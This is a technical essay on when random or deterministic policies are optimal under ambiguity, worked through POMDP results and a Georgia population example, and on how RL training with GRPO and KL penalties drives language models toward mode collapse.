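In the maze, the agent mixes actions that are each right in one of the hidden states. Ambiguity can also favour an action that would be wrong in all of them. Montúfar and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the agent repeatedly lands in one of two states that look alike, with equal probability. It has three actions:

- Action A earns a large reward in one state and a large penalty in the other.
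- Action B does the reverse.
- The safe action carries a moderate penalty in both states, but leads to a further state where every action earns a large reward.

For example, suppose the large reward is 10, the large penalty is −10 and the moderate penalty is −1. After a guess, the agent returns to the start and spends one step there without reward before landing in one of the two states again. An agent that sees the state chooses correctly every time and earns 10 every two steps, or 5 per step. An agent that can't tell the states apart averages 0 if it guesses, whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin. If it takes the safe action first, it earns −1 + 10 = 9 every three steps, or 3 per step.

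The safe action is therefore the best choice under ambiguity, although an agent that could see the state would never take it. The best policy here is also deterministic, so ambiguity changes which action the agent should take but gives it no reason to randomize. For a language model, asking the user what they meant can be the safe action.

Whether the safe action is better than guessing depends on the penalties. If a wrong guess has no penalty and the safe action has a penalty of 4, guessing earns an average of 2.5 per step, compared with 2 for playing safe.

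An agent may also need to mix safe and risky actions. Montúfar and Rauh evaluated 861 policies on a numerical version of this problem, and with a discount factor of 0.6 the best one mixed two actions. They warn that the actions in an optimal mixture need not be the ones the agent would choose if it knew the state. A learning algorithm that considers only those actions could miss the best policy.

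### How hard it is to find the best policy

In 1994, Littman proved that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. One reason to expect difficulty is the number of such policies. With four actions and 30 observations, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

Allowing randomness can make the search harder still. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) showed that finding the best random policy is NP-hard even for an agent that observes nothing. The best deterministic policy for such an agent is easy to find, because the agent can only repeat one action forever, so there are only as many policies as actions.

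The proof uses a problem much like the two-state example. Each action corresponds to a point in a network, and the agent incurs a penalty if it repeats its last action or chooses a point linked to it. If the agent spreads its choices evenly over m points with no links between them, it is penalized only when it repeats itself, which happens 1/m of the time. The best policy spreads its choices over the largest set of unlinked points. Finding the best policy would therefore give the size of that set, and finding that size is a well-known NP-hard problem.

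Exact answers can also be hard to compute. The best probability in the corridor is 2 − √2, which cannot be written as a fraction, and larger problems can involve long sums of square roots. Vlassis and colleagues show that deciding whether a random policy can reach a given target is at least as hard as comparing such a sum with a whole number, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) notes that deciding whether a memoryless policy can reach a goal with a given probability is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

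These results describe the hardest cases, and some special cases are easy. For the agent that observes nothing, Vlassis and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is optimal if, under each action, moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there. The agent can then find the best policy by trying each action in turn.

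### What learning algorithms found in practice

Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, tested how well a standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), performs when states look alike. Sarsa(λ) keeps a fading record of recent observations and actions. When a reward arrives, the algorithm updates its value estimates for all the recent choices, changing the latest ones most. Feedback can therefore reach a choice made several ambiguous observations earlier, which reduces the errors that come from looking only one step ahead.

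The algorithm searched for deterministic policies, and on some problems these did nearly as well as an agent with full information. In a grid where the agent could see only the eight surrounding squares, the learned policy needed a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares. An agent that knew its position would need 404. In a simulated office with unreliable sensors, the learned policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of trials. The best earlier policy in the comparison, a hybrid method that used memory, did so in 58.6%, though its median trial was shorter. That earlier policy was an approximation, so this result does not mean that memory was useless there.

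On a smaller grid, memoryless policies did badly. This was the grid world from the previous section, in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 deterministic memoryless policies and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one. It keeps walking into a wall in one corner until a chance slip moves it along, so even this deterministic policy relies on randomness, supplied by the environment. The results of Williams and Singh on the same grid allow a comparison of randomness and memory:

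| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy, current observation only | 0.024 |
| Learned random policy, current observation only | 0.047 |
| Best deterministic policy, current and previous observation | 0.112 |
| Earlier policy based on beliefs | 0.12 |

Randomness doubled the reward, but remembering a single observation more than quadrupled it. With this memory, Loch and Singh's algorithm took less than a minute of computing time, compared with 42 minutes for the policy based on beliefs. In another problem, where a shuttle carries supplies between two space stations, the average reward rose from 1.02 with no memory to 1.37 with one past observation and 1.80 with two. The last figure matched the best methods that used full beliefs.

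Where randomness helped, the learned policies often used it sparingly. In Williams and Singh's server problem, half of all jobs were of one type, and the policy sent 73% of these to the server that handled them fastest and 25% to another server. For each of the other two types, it sent about 90% or more of the jobs to the best-suited server. The exception was a five-way version of scissors-paper-stone in which the opponent learned from the agent's past choices, so any fixed choice eventually lost every round. The best policy plays stone and water a third of the time each and the other three options a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 rounds, every learned probability was within one percentage point of these values.

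Researchers still disagree about how often random policies are worth using. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) cites experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on a general advantage for random policies. In 60% of a large set of test problems, memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value for an agent with full memory. Van Zuijlen and Antunes search only for deterministic policies, which they consider more suitable where predictability and safety matter. But their policies may use a different rule at each time step, so the agent must know what step it is on. With that knowledge, the agent in the corridor can take a direct route of three steps instead of a random walk of nearly 12.

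## One ambiguous question answered once

Unlike the agent in the corridor, a language model that answers a single question never returns to the same situation. If its reward depends only on that answer, no random policy can beat the best deterministic one.

### The population of Georgia

Suppose many people ask a model, "What is the population of Georgia?" The US state has about 11 million people and the country has about 4 million. Assume that 60% of users mean the state, 40% mean the country, and nothing in the prompt shows which. The model replies with one figure and receives a reward of 1 if the user wanted that figure and 0 otherwise.

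In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use a similar question, "What is the capital of Georgia?", whose answers are Atlanta and Tbilisi. They call a question ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under one interpretation. The population question is ambiguous by this definition, because neither Georgia has both 11 million and 4 million inhabitants. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once.

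If the model answers for the state with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1−p), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2p.

| Policy | Probability of answering for the state | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the state | 100% | 0.60 |
| In proportion to what users mean | 60% | 0.52 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always the country | 0% | 0.40 |

Answering in proportion does worse than always answering for the state, though it may look like the fairest policy. It gives the country's figure in 40% of replies, and 60% of the people who receive those replies wanted the state's. If a share q of users intend the more common meaning, answering in proportion lowers the share who get the figure they wanted by (2q−1)(1−q), compared with always answering for that meaning. The loss is 0.08 here. It is largest, at 0.125, when three-quarters of users mean the same thing, and zero when they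 split evenly.

People still often choose in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *probability matching*. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) cites evidence of it in humans, pigeons, fish and bees. In one comparison the paper describes, Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always stuck to the better option.

### Why some single answer is always best

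The same result holds for any number of meanings and any way of scoring one answer. Let q(m) be the share of users who mean m, p(y) the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y, m) the reward for giving y to a user who means m. The expected reward is

Σ_y p(y) R(y), where R(y) = Σ_m q(m) r(y, m)

R(y) is the average reward for giving answer y to everyone, and it does not depend on the model's probabilities. The expected reward is therefore linear in those probabilities. It is a weighted average of the R values, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and always giving the answer with the largest R is optimal. If two answers tie for the largest R, any mixture of the two is also optimal.

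The best policy doesn't depend on the size of the lead. Even if only 51% of users mean the state, the model should still answer for the state every time, and the other 49% will get the wrong figure.

Penalties don't change the argument either. If a wrong figure scores −1 instead of 0, always answering for the state earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and answering in proportion earns 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. A reply that gives both figures is another possible answer with its own R. Without the penalty, always answering for the state earns 0.6, so the model should always give both figures if graders score that reply 0.9 whatever the user meant, and never if they score it 0.5.

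In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) presents this as the standard argument against randomizing and asks when its assumptions fail. One assumption is that the choice does not affect the hidden state. This holds for the Georgia question, because 60% of users mean the US state however the model answers. In the corridor, the agent's choices determine how often it is in each cell, so its expected return follows a curve that peaks in the middle instead of a straight line.

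A cost that depends on several decisions together can also produce a curve. In Icard's example, a driver comes to a stop sign at an empty crossing. Stopping costs 1.1 in wear on the car. Driving through carries a 10% risk of a ticket costing 20, so its expected cost is 2. The driver should stop, and deciding by coin toss can't bring the expected cost below 1.1.

Suppose there are 35 stop signs and the wear compounds, so that stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ. The best plan is to stop at 32 and drive through 3, for an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow that plan. Always stopping costs 28.1, but driving through each sign with 10% probability costs 27.4 on average.

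### A user who keeps asking

Return to Georgia, and suppose that a user who gets the wrong figure opens a new conversation and asks again, until the right figure appears. The model remembers nothing between conversations, so its probabilities are the same each time. An answer with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so the expected number of tries across all users is

0.6/p + 0.4/(1−p)

or, with any number of meanings, the sum of q/p. Raising the probability of an answer slightly reduces this sum at a rate of q/p². At the minimum, these rates must be equal for all answers, since otherwise moving some probability from one answer to another would help. Each p must therefore be proportional to the square root of its q. For Georgia, √0.6 and √0.4 are about 0.775 and 0.632, which gives probabilities of 55% and 45%. The expected number of tries is then (0.775 + 0.632)², or about 1.98.

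| Policy | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Always the state | Infinite, since 40% of users never get their figure |
| State 99% of the time | 40.6 |
| State 90% of the time | 4.67 |
| State 60% of the time | 2 |
| State 55% of the time | 1.98 |
| State 50% of the time | 2 |
| With memory: the state first, then the country | 1.4 |

Answering in proportion and picking a meaning uniformly at random both take two tries on average, or n tries with n meanings. The square-root rule barely improves on this when the shares are close. But if 95% of users meant the state, it would answer for the state 81% of the time and need an average of 1.44 tries instead of 2.

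This rule appears in several fields. *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (2016) calls it the square-root principle and applies it to random searches for a hidden target. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (2021) proves it for software that searches for a working program by drawing candidates at random, without recording which ones it has tried.

Eysenbach and Levine derive the rule for an agent that repeats a task until it succeeds. In one of their examples, a cookie is in one of two jars, and someone who always looks in the same jar may never find it. In another, a patient returns to a physician every week until a treatment works. The second example is a less convincing case for randomness, because a physician who keeps notes would not prescribe a drug that has already failed.

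In practice, many users give up. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, derive a formula that covers this case if their discount factor γ is taken as the probability that a user asks again after a wrong answer. The expected number of wrong answers per user is then the sum of

q(1−p) / (1 − γ(1−p))

over the possible meanings. At γ = 0, every user asks once, the formula is linear, and always answering for the state is best. At γ = 1, nobody gives up and the square-root rule applies. For Georgia, the best policy remains deterministic until γ reaches about 0.18. If half of disappointed users ask again, the best policy answers for the state 65% of the time. About 68% of users then eventually get their figure, compared with 60% if the model always answers for the state.

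These calculations assume that users can tell when an answer is wrong. Someone who wants the population of the country and reads "about 11 million" may believe it. People usually ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, so γ is probably low for such questions.

### An agent that repeats its wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of retries with FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten labels. The agent guesses each picture's label. A correct guess ends the round with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and tested it on new ones.

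The trained agent always gave the same label to the same picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or wrong 20 times in a row. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with one variant that began guessing at random after a first mistake and another that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better on new ones.

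Suppose the first guess is right 90% of the time. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess averages 0.1 × 20 = 2 wrong guesses per picture. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces this to about 0.9. Elimination averages between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how soon the right label comes up.

The agent is uncertain even though the pictures are unambiguous, because it has seen only some of the possible pictures and several ways of labelling a new one are consistent with its training. Ghosh and colleagues treat the correct labelling as a hidden state, so the agent's lack of knowledge has the same effect as an aliased input. They call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP* and prove that elimination is the best strategy for an agent with memory and that the square-root rule is best for one without memory when γ = 1.

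Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn either strategy. Once it has learned the labels of all the training pictures, its first guess is always right, so it never needs a second. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) makes a similar argument about reasoning in language models. A model that has memorized the training answers already earns the full reward, so it has no incentive to reconsider an answer, even though doing so could help on new problems.

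One possible remedy is an entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine show that maximizing reward plus entropy makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so a reward of ½ ln q gives the square-root rule. On ten randomly generated problems with five actions each, the method converged to the policy that needed the fewest tries. But the developer must already know q to set this reward, and Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their general proof gives no way to find the right reward.

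Ghosh and colleagues prove that a bonus that ignores what the agent is uncertain about can fail badly. Suppose the Georgia model earns the usual reward of 1 or 0 plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1. With a 60–40 split of users, the best policy answers for the state 88% of the time, and users need 4 tries on average. With a 95–5 split, it answers for the country about once in 8,100 conversations, and the average rises to about 406 tries, compared with 1.44 under the square-root rule.

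Ghosh and colleagues also propose a method that ties randomness to uncertainty. It trains four policies, each on a different random selection of a video game's training levels, penalizes disagreement between them, and combines them into one. An action stays likely in the combined policy if any of the four favours it. In three of four games, after training on 200 levels, this method scored higher on new levels than a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus. In the fourth, it scored about the same.

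A chat model often has the memory that the image-guessing agent lacked, because its earlier answers are still in the conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a small model would use this memory. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding one answer per problem, and then told it to try again after each mistake. On nearly 70% of the problems it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

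They then trained models on whole conversations, giving less reward for later successes and penalizing repeated answers. With this training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 88.5% of the mathematics problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after training on single answers. The models they trained had at most 7 billion parameters, and the benefit may depend on the setup. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared similar kinds of training on grade-school mathematics and found that multi-turn training helped little.

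### Two independent samples

Randomness can also pay when the model answers twice and earns the reward if either answer is right. The model fails only if both samples miss. For users who mean the state this has probability (1−p)², and for the others p². The expected reward is therefore

1 − 0.6(1−p)² − 0.4p²

The slope of this curve is 1.2(1−p) − 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.6, so answering in proportion is now the best policy. It earns 0.76, while always answering for the state still earns 0.6 because the second sample repeats the first.

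The exact match between the best probabilities and the users' shares is special to two samples and two meanings. If three meanings had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the best probabilities for two samples would be about 61%, 35% and 3%. With three samples, the Georgia model should answer for the state 55% of the time, and with ten samples, 51%. As the number of samples grows, it becomes less important to favour the more common answer and more important to include both.

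This reward is called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that developers train on it mainly to keep a model's answers diverse, so that the model keeps exploring and finds correct solutions.

Moving from always answering with the state to a 60–40 split raises the two-sample reward from 0.6 to 0.76 but lowers the single-answer reward from 0.6 to 0.52, so users who see only one answer are worse off. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines another way that training on pass@k can reduce single-answer accuracy. All prompts share the same model parameters, so an update that helps on some prompts can hurt on others.

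Pass@k also does not favour a mixture on every ambiguous prompt. If the answer key for the Georgia question lists only the state's figure, the expected reward is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, which is highest when the model always gives that figure. A mixture is best only if the accepted answer varies between users who type the same words. Even then, two independent samples cover two meanings inefficiently, because with a 60–40 split they agree 52% of the time. A model that remembers its first answer can give the other one second and always succeed. Developers can also reward a model for a set of answers given together.

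### An uncertain or hostile reward

A developer may not know what share of users mean the state, but this uncertainty alone gives no reason to randomize. If the developer thinks the share could be 50% or 70%, with equal probability, the average is 60% and the original calculation applies.

Randomness helps when the developer wants to guard against the worst case, in which an opponent knows the model's probabilities and chooses what the users mean. If the model always answers for the state, the opponent makes every user mean the country, and the reward is 0. If the model chooses between the two answers by flipping a fair coin, the reward is 0.5 on average, whatever the opponent does.

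If the share is between 40% and 70%, always answering for the state guarantees only 0.4, while the coin guarantees 0.5. But if the share is between 55% and 65%, always answering for the state guarantees 0.55, which is better than the coin.

The same reasoning favours mixing moves in rock-paper-scissors, but Icard points out that the argument depends on the opponent being able to respond. Against a player who is slightly more likely to choose rock and cannot anticipate the reply, always playing paper is better than any mixture.

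Eysenbach and Levine prove that an entropy bonus protects a policy against an opponent that alters its rewards. The opponent picks any probability distribution u over the actions and changes the reward of each action a from r(a) to r(a) − ln u(a). It does the most harm by copying the policy's own distribution, and the average change then equals the policy's entropy. Maximizing reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case reward against this opponent. In their example, two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. Always taking the better one guarantees 2, while taking it 73% of the time guarantees about 2.31.

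*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) extends this idea to changes in how the environment responds to actions, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) extends it to KL penalties. For example, if the reference model splits 60–40 on the Georgia question and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the best policy answers for the state about 92% of the time. The opponent's worst change lowers the reward for the state's figure from 0.6 to 0.56 and raises the reward for the country's from 0.4 to 0.56, so both answers earn the same reward.

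These guarantees are narrower than they may sound. The mathematical form of the bonus or penalty determines the opponent's options, rather than evidence about how rewards actually vary, and people who ask about Georgia are not trying to trick the model. The argument is stronger when someone is studying a system to exploit it.

### Random answers and expressed uncertainty

When a model splits its answers 60–40, users don't learn that the question is ambiguous. One user reads "about 11 million" and another reads "about 4 million", with no qualification. Each user also has a 48% chance of getting the wrong figure, compared with 40% if the model always gave the answer more likely to be right.

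By contrast, a model can always reply, "About 11 million, if you mean the US state," so that someone who meant the country knows to ask again. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train models to qualify their answers. The method samples an answer from the model, estimates the model's confidence in each claim, and adds a matching hedge. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to hedge without changing the distribution of its underlying answers.

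Without such training, models tend to sound more certain than their samples warrant. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compared how decisive a model's answers sounded with how consistent they were across samples, and found that the two matched poorly in the Gemini and GPT models of the time. Asking the models to express uncertainty helped only slightly.

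It may work better to show a model its own samples before it chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or decline. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models, when shown their samples, tended to answer directly if the samples agreed and to ask or decline if they differed. Instructions alone did not produce this pattern.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a standard called *faithful uncertainty*: the confidence a model expresses in an answer should match how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. A model that splits its answers 60–40 on the Georgia question and never hedges fails this standard.

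But a model that always answers "about 11 million" meets the standard without hedging, because it would give the same answer again, even though 40% of users wanted a different figure. Yona and colleagues limit their argument to questions with one clear answer, where repeating an answer does not hide a second meaning. On an ambiguous question, a model can meet the standard by becoming deterministic, without telling users anything more.

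## How training turns a small lead into a single answer

When each user asks once, a model earns the most by always giving the answer with the highest average reward. But a base model usually starts with its probability spread over several answers, and training shifts that probability in small steps, so the resulting model depends on when developers stop. The path of training also matters when two answers earn the same reward. Dropping one doesn't increase expected reward, but training often drops one anyway. This is *mode collapse*, the concentration of probability on one or a few responses when others are as good or also plausible.

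### What one update does

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple model of this process. Each possible answer i has a number z_i, its *logit*, and the probability of the answer is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Language models use the same formula, the softmax, to turn their scores for the next token (logits) into probabilities. The logarithm of p_i/p_j is z_i − z_j, so the ratio of two answers' probabilities depends only on their two logits.

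Let r_i be the reward for answer i and r̄ the model's current average reward. The *advantage* of an answer is a_i = r_i − r̄. Raising z_i slightly raises p_i at the rate p_i(1−p_i) and lowers every other probability p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Expected reward therefore changes at the rate

p_i(1−p_i) r_i − Σ_(k≠i) p_i p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − r̄) = p_i a_i

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope, so the logarithm of p_i/p_j changes at the rate

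p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The factor p_i is there because the model learns only from answers it gives. A common answer with a positive advantage gets more reinforcement than a rare one with the same advantage.

In the Georgia example, giving the state's figure earns an average reward of 0.6, and giving the country's earns 0.4. A model that starts with a 60–40 split in favour of the state has an average reward of 0.52, so the advantages are 0.08 and −0.12. Multiplying each advantage by the probability of its answer gives 0.048 and −0.048, so the log of the ratio between the two probabilities rises at a rate of 0.096. With a step size of 1, the first update raises the state's probability from 60% to 62.3%, the second to 64.5% and the third to 66.5%.

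| Updates (approximate) | Probability of the state's figure | Ratio of state to country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 80% | 4 |
| 29 | 90% | 9 |
| 265 | 99% | 99 |
| 2,500 | 99.9% | 999 |

The updates shrink as the country's figure becomes rare. The update to that figure multiplies its disadvantage by its small probability, and the average reward gets close to the reward for the state's figure, so the state's figure has little advantage left. The model therefore loses most of its variety early in training and the rest very slowly.

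### A rare answer that is better

With only two answers, the better one gains at every step, even if it starts far behind. A third answer can change this. Suppose the model sometimes gives both figures, which graders again score 0.9. It starts by giving the state figure 60% of the time, the country figure 38% and both figures 2%, so its average reward is 0.53.

The reply with both figures has by far the largest advantage, 0.37, but multiplying that by the reply's probability gives only 0.0074. The same calculation for the state's figure, which has an advantage of 0.07, gives 0.042. Over about 70 updates, the common, mediocre answer therefore goes from 30 times as likely as the rare, good one to nearly 60 times as likely.

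The trend then reverses. As the country's figure disappears, the average reward approaches 0.6, and the state's figure loses its advantage while the reply with both figures keeps a large one. With exact gradients and enough time, the model learns to give both figures. But real training has to sample that reply to reinforce it, and if the model gives it 2% of the time, a batch of eight answers has only a 15% chance of including it. If training stops early, the model gives one figure more confidently than before and mentions the other reading less often.

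### Two right answers and one wrong one

Now suppose the grader accepts either figure. The state's and the country's both earn 1, and a wrong figure, such as 20 million, earns 0. If the wrong figure has probability w, the average reward is 1 − w, so both right answers have an advantage of w. The log-ratio between them changes at the rate

w (p₁ − p₂)

Training increases the lead of the more common right answer, although that answer is no better. This happens only while the wrong answer has some probability. If every answer the model gives is right, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change.

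A model that starts with 50% for the state, 30% for the country and 20% for the wrong figure follows this path:

| Wrong figure | State | Country | Ratio of state to country | Updates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 1.9 | 4 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.7 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 | 570 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 3% | 28 | 5,300 |

Eliminating the first half of the errors hardly affects the balance. Most of the damage comes once accuracy is above 99%, when more training can barely improve it. A developer who watched only the reward would see almost no change between the third row and the last, even though the country's share fell from 21% to 3%.

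The two logits rise at rates wp₁ and wp₂. Since each p is proportional to e^z, the difference e^(−z₂) − e^(−z₁) stays constant. As z₁ grows, e^(−z₁) approaches zero, so e^(−z₂) approaches a fixed positive number. The second answer's logit levels off while the leader's keeps rising, and the ratio p₁/p₂ grows without limit.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when training maximizes expected reward, regardless of the exploration method, regularization or optimization algorithm. In their model, even equally good answers eventually collapse to one as long as a wrong answer is possible, because the softmax never gives the wrong answer a probability of exactly zero. An exact tie between the right answers would persist under exact gradients, but random sampling breaks it.

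The ratio between the two right answers eventually grows with the square root of the number of updates, which is slower than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe. Exponential growth would require the gap between p_i a_i and p_j a_j to stay at least constant, but here the gap shrinks as the wrong answer disappears. In the two-answer Georgia example, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of updates. Stopping early can therefore preserve a good deal of variety.

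The result also depends on the algorithm. *Natural policy gradient*, a standard alternative, corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution. In this model it moves each logit by a_i instead of p_i a_i. Two answers with equal rewards have equal advantages, so they keep their original ratio. The model in the table would end with 62.5% for the state and 37.5% for the country. Answers with unequal rewards separate faster, and this time the growth is exponential. The Georgia model would reach 99% for the state after about 21 updates instead of 265.

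TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn had already suspected the factor p_i in 2023. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, they proposed an alternative form of the advantage under which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed distance from its starting point. In their tests beyond small tabular problems, the policy did not collapse, but it was unclear where it would settle.

Most verifiable-reward training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers in a group are right, their advantages are all zero. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no wrong answer and so don't change the model. Dividing by the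 standard deviation enlarges the updates from the other groups, about threefold when one answer in eight is wrong.

Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a grid where two endpoints earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The agent found both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly all its runs finished at the one with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. A language model can have the same imbalance, since an answer reached by many lines of reasoning starts with a lead over an equally good answer reached by few.

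They also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions. After GRPO with a KL penalty, the model's samples covered 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid solutions in the three sets. When training instead divided each answer's reward by its frequency, coverage was between 44% and 90%, so the same model could produce far more of the solutions. Because these results compare only trained models, we can't tell how much variety GRPO removed and how much the model never had.

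The equations give each complete answer its own logit, but in a real model all answers share parameters. The mechanism probably still operates where two answers diverge at a single token, such as the first digit of a population figure, because the model chooses that token with a softmax.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes the destination. Let q_i be the base model's probability for answer i. The objective becomes

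Σ p_i r_i − β Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must make no difference, so r_i − β ln(p_i/q_i) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

p_i = q_i e^(r_i/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r_i/β).

For Georgia, the base probability and the reward are both 0.6 for the state and 0.4 for the country, so the ratio of state answers to country answers is 1.5 × e^(0.2/β). The table also gives the *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when the model always gives the same answer and 0.69 when it splits evenly between two.

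| Penalty strength β | Probability of the state's figure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 60% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | All but about 1 in 730 million | 0.00 |

The penalty on an answer grows as that answer becomes more common than it was in the base model. Once the penalty makes the two answers equally valuable, making the leading one even more common no longer improves the objective. The dynamics that produce full collapse therefore change when the objective includes the penalty.

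The strength of the penalty can also decide which answer is most likely. In the example with three replies, the base model gives the state's figure 30 times as often as both figures, but the reply with both gets 0.3 more reward. The two are equally likely at the optimum when 0.3/β = ln 30, or β = 0.088. The model still mostly gives the state's figure if the penalty is stronger than this, and mostly gives both figures if it is weaker.

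### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

In theory, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps a positive probability on every answer the base model can give, so the penalty looks like a safeguard against mode collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into solutions and another to detect them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, partly to avoid mode collapse.

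A positive probability can be too small to matter, however. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer that earns 0.1 more than another becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely if the base model gave both equally often. Even if 51% of users meant an ambiguous question one way and 49% the other, the rewards would differ by 0.02, and the less common reading would appear about once in 500 million answers.

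In GX-Chen and colleagues' other case, two answers earn the same reward. If r_i = r_j, the exponential factors cancel and the optimum has the same ratio p_i/p_j as the base model, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare right answer more likely relative to a common one. If the base model gives one right answer 1,000 times as often as another, so will the best penalized policy. They call this collapse too, but unlike in the Georgia table, training has only preserved an imbalance that was already there.

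In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, was asked for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and either number earned the same reward if the format was correct. Across several random seeds and penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model was already more likely to produce.

The path training took explains this result better than the optimum does. The optimum would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so no run should have settled on 2. Chance in the early samples could put either number ahead, and while the model still gave badly formatted answers, which earned nothing, the leading number could pull further ahead. GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a version that raised the reward for the rarer correct answer. Many of those runs produced both numbers almost equally often, which shows that the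 model was capable of mixing.

With a weak penalty, training can overshoot the optimum and take very long to return. In the example with two right answers and one wrong one, the optimum for a small β is close to 62.5% for the state and 37.5% for the country. With β = 0.001, the state's share first climbs to about 90% before the penalty outweighs the effect of the remaining errors. Returning to the optimum then takes thousands more updates.

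### A model that cannot reach the optimum

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) examines rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for any other. All policies that give only valid answers tie for the highest expected reward, and a small penalty on KL divergence from the base model, weighted by β, breaks the tie. As β approaches 0, the optimal policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the base model with its invalid answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. Among all policies that give only valid answers, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

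With this kind of reward, high accuracy doesn't require a very small β. If the base model is right 10% of the time, the optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Dymetman suggests developers choose the accuracy they want and calculate β from it, since the same β gives different accuracies for strong and weak base models.

These results assume that the model can represent any distribution. Dymetman argues that real models often cannot represent the filtered model, and that a weak penalty then favours collapse. To repeat one valid answer, a model only has to learn one token at each position, whereas spreading probability over all the valid answers in the right proportions requires coordination across the whole text. When β is small, a slight gain in validity outweighs a large departure from the base model, so the objective favours the repetitive policy.

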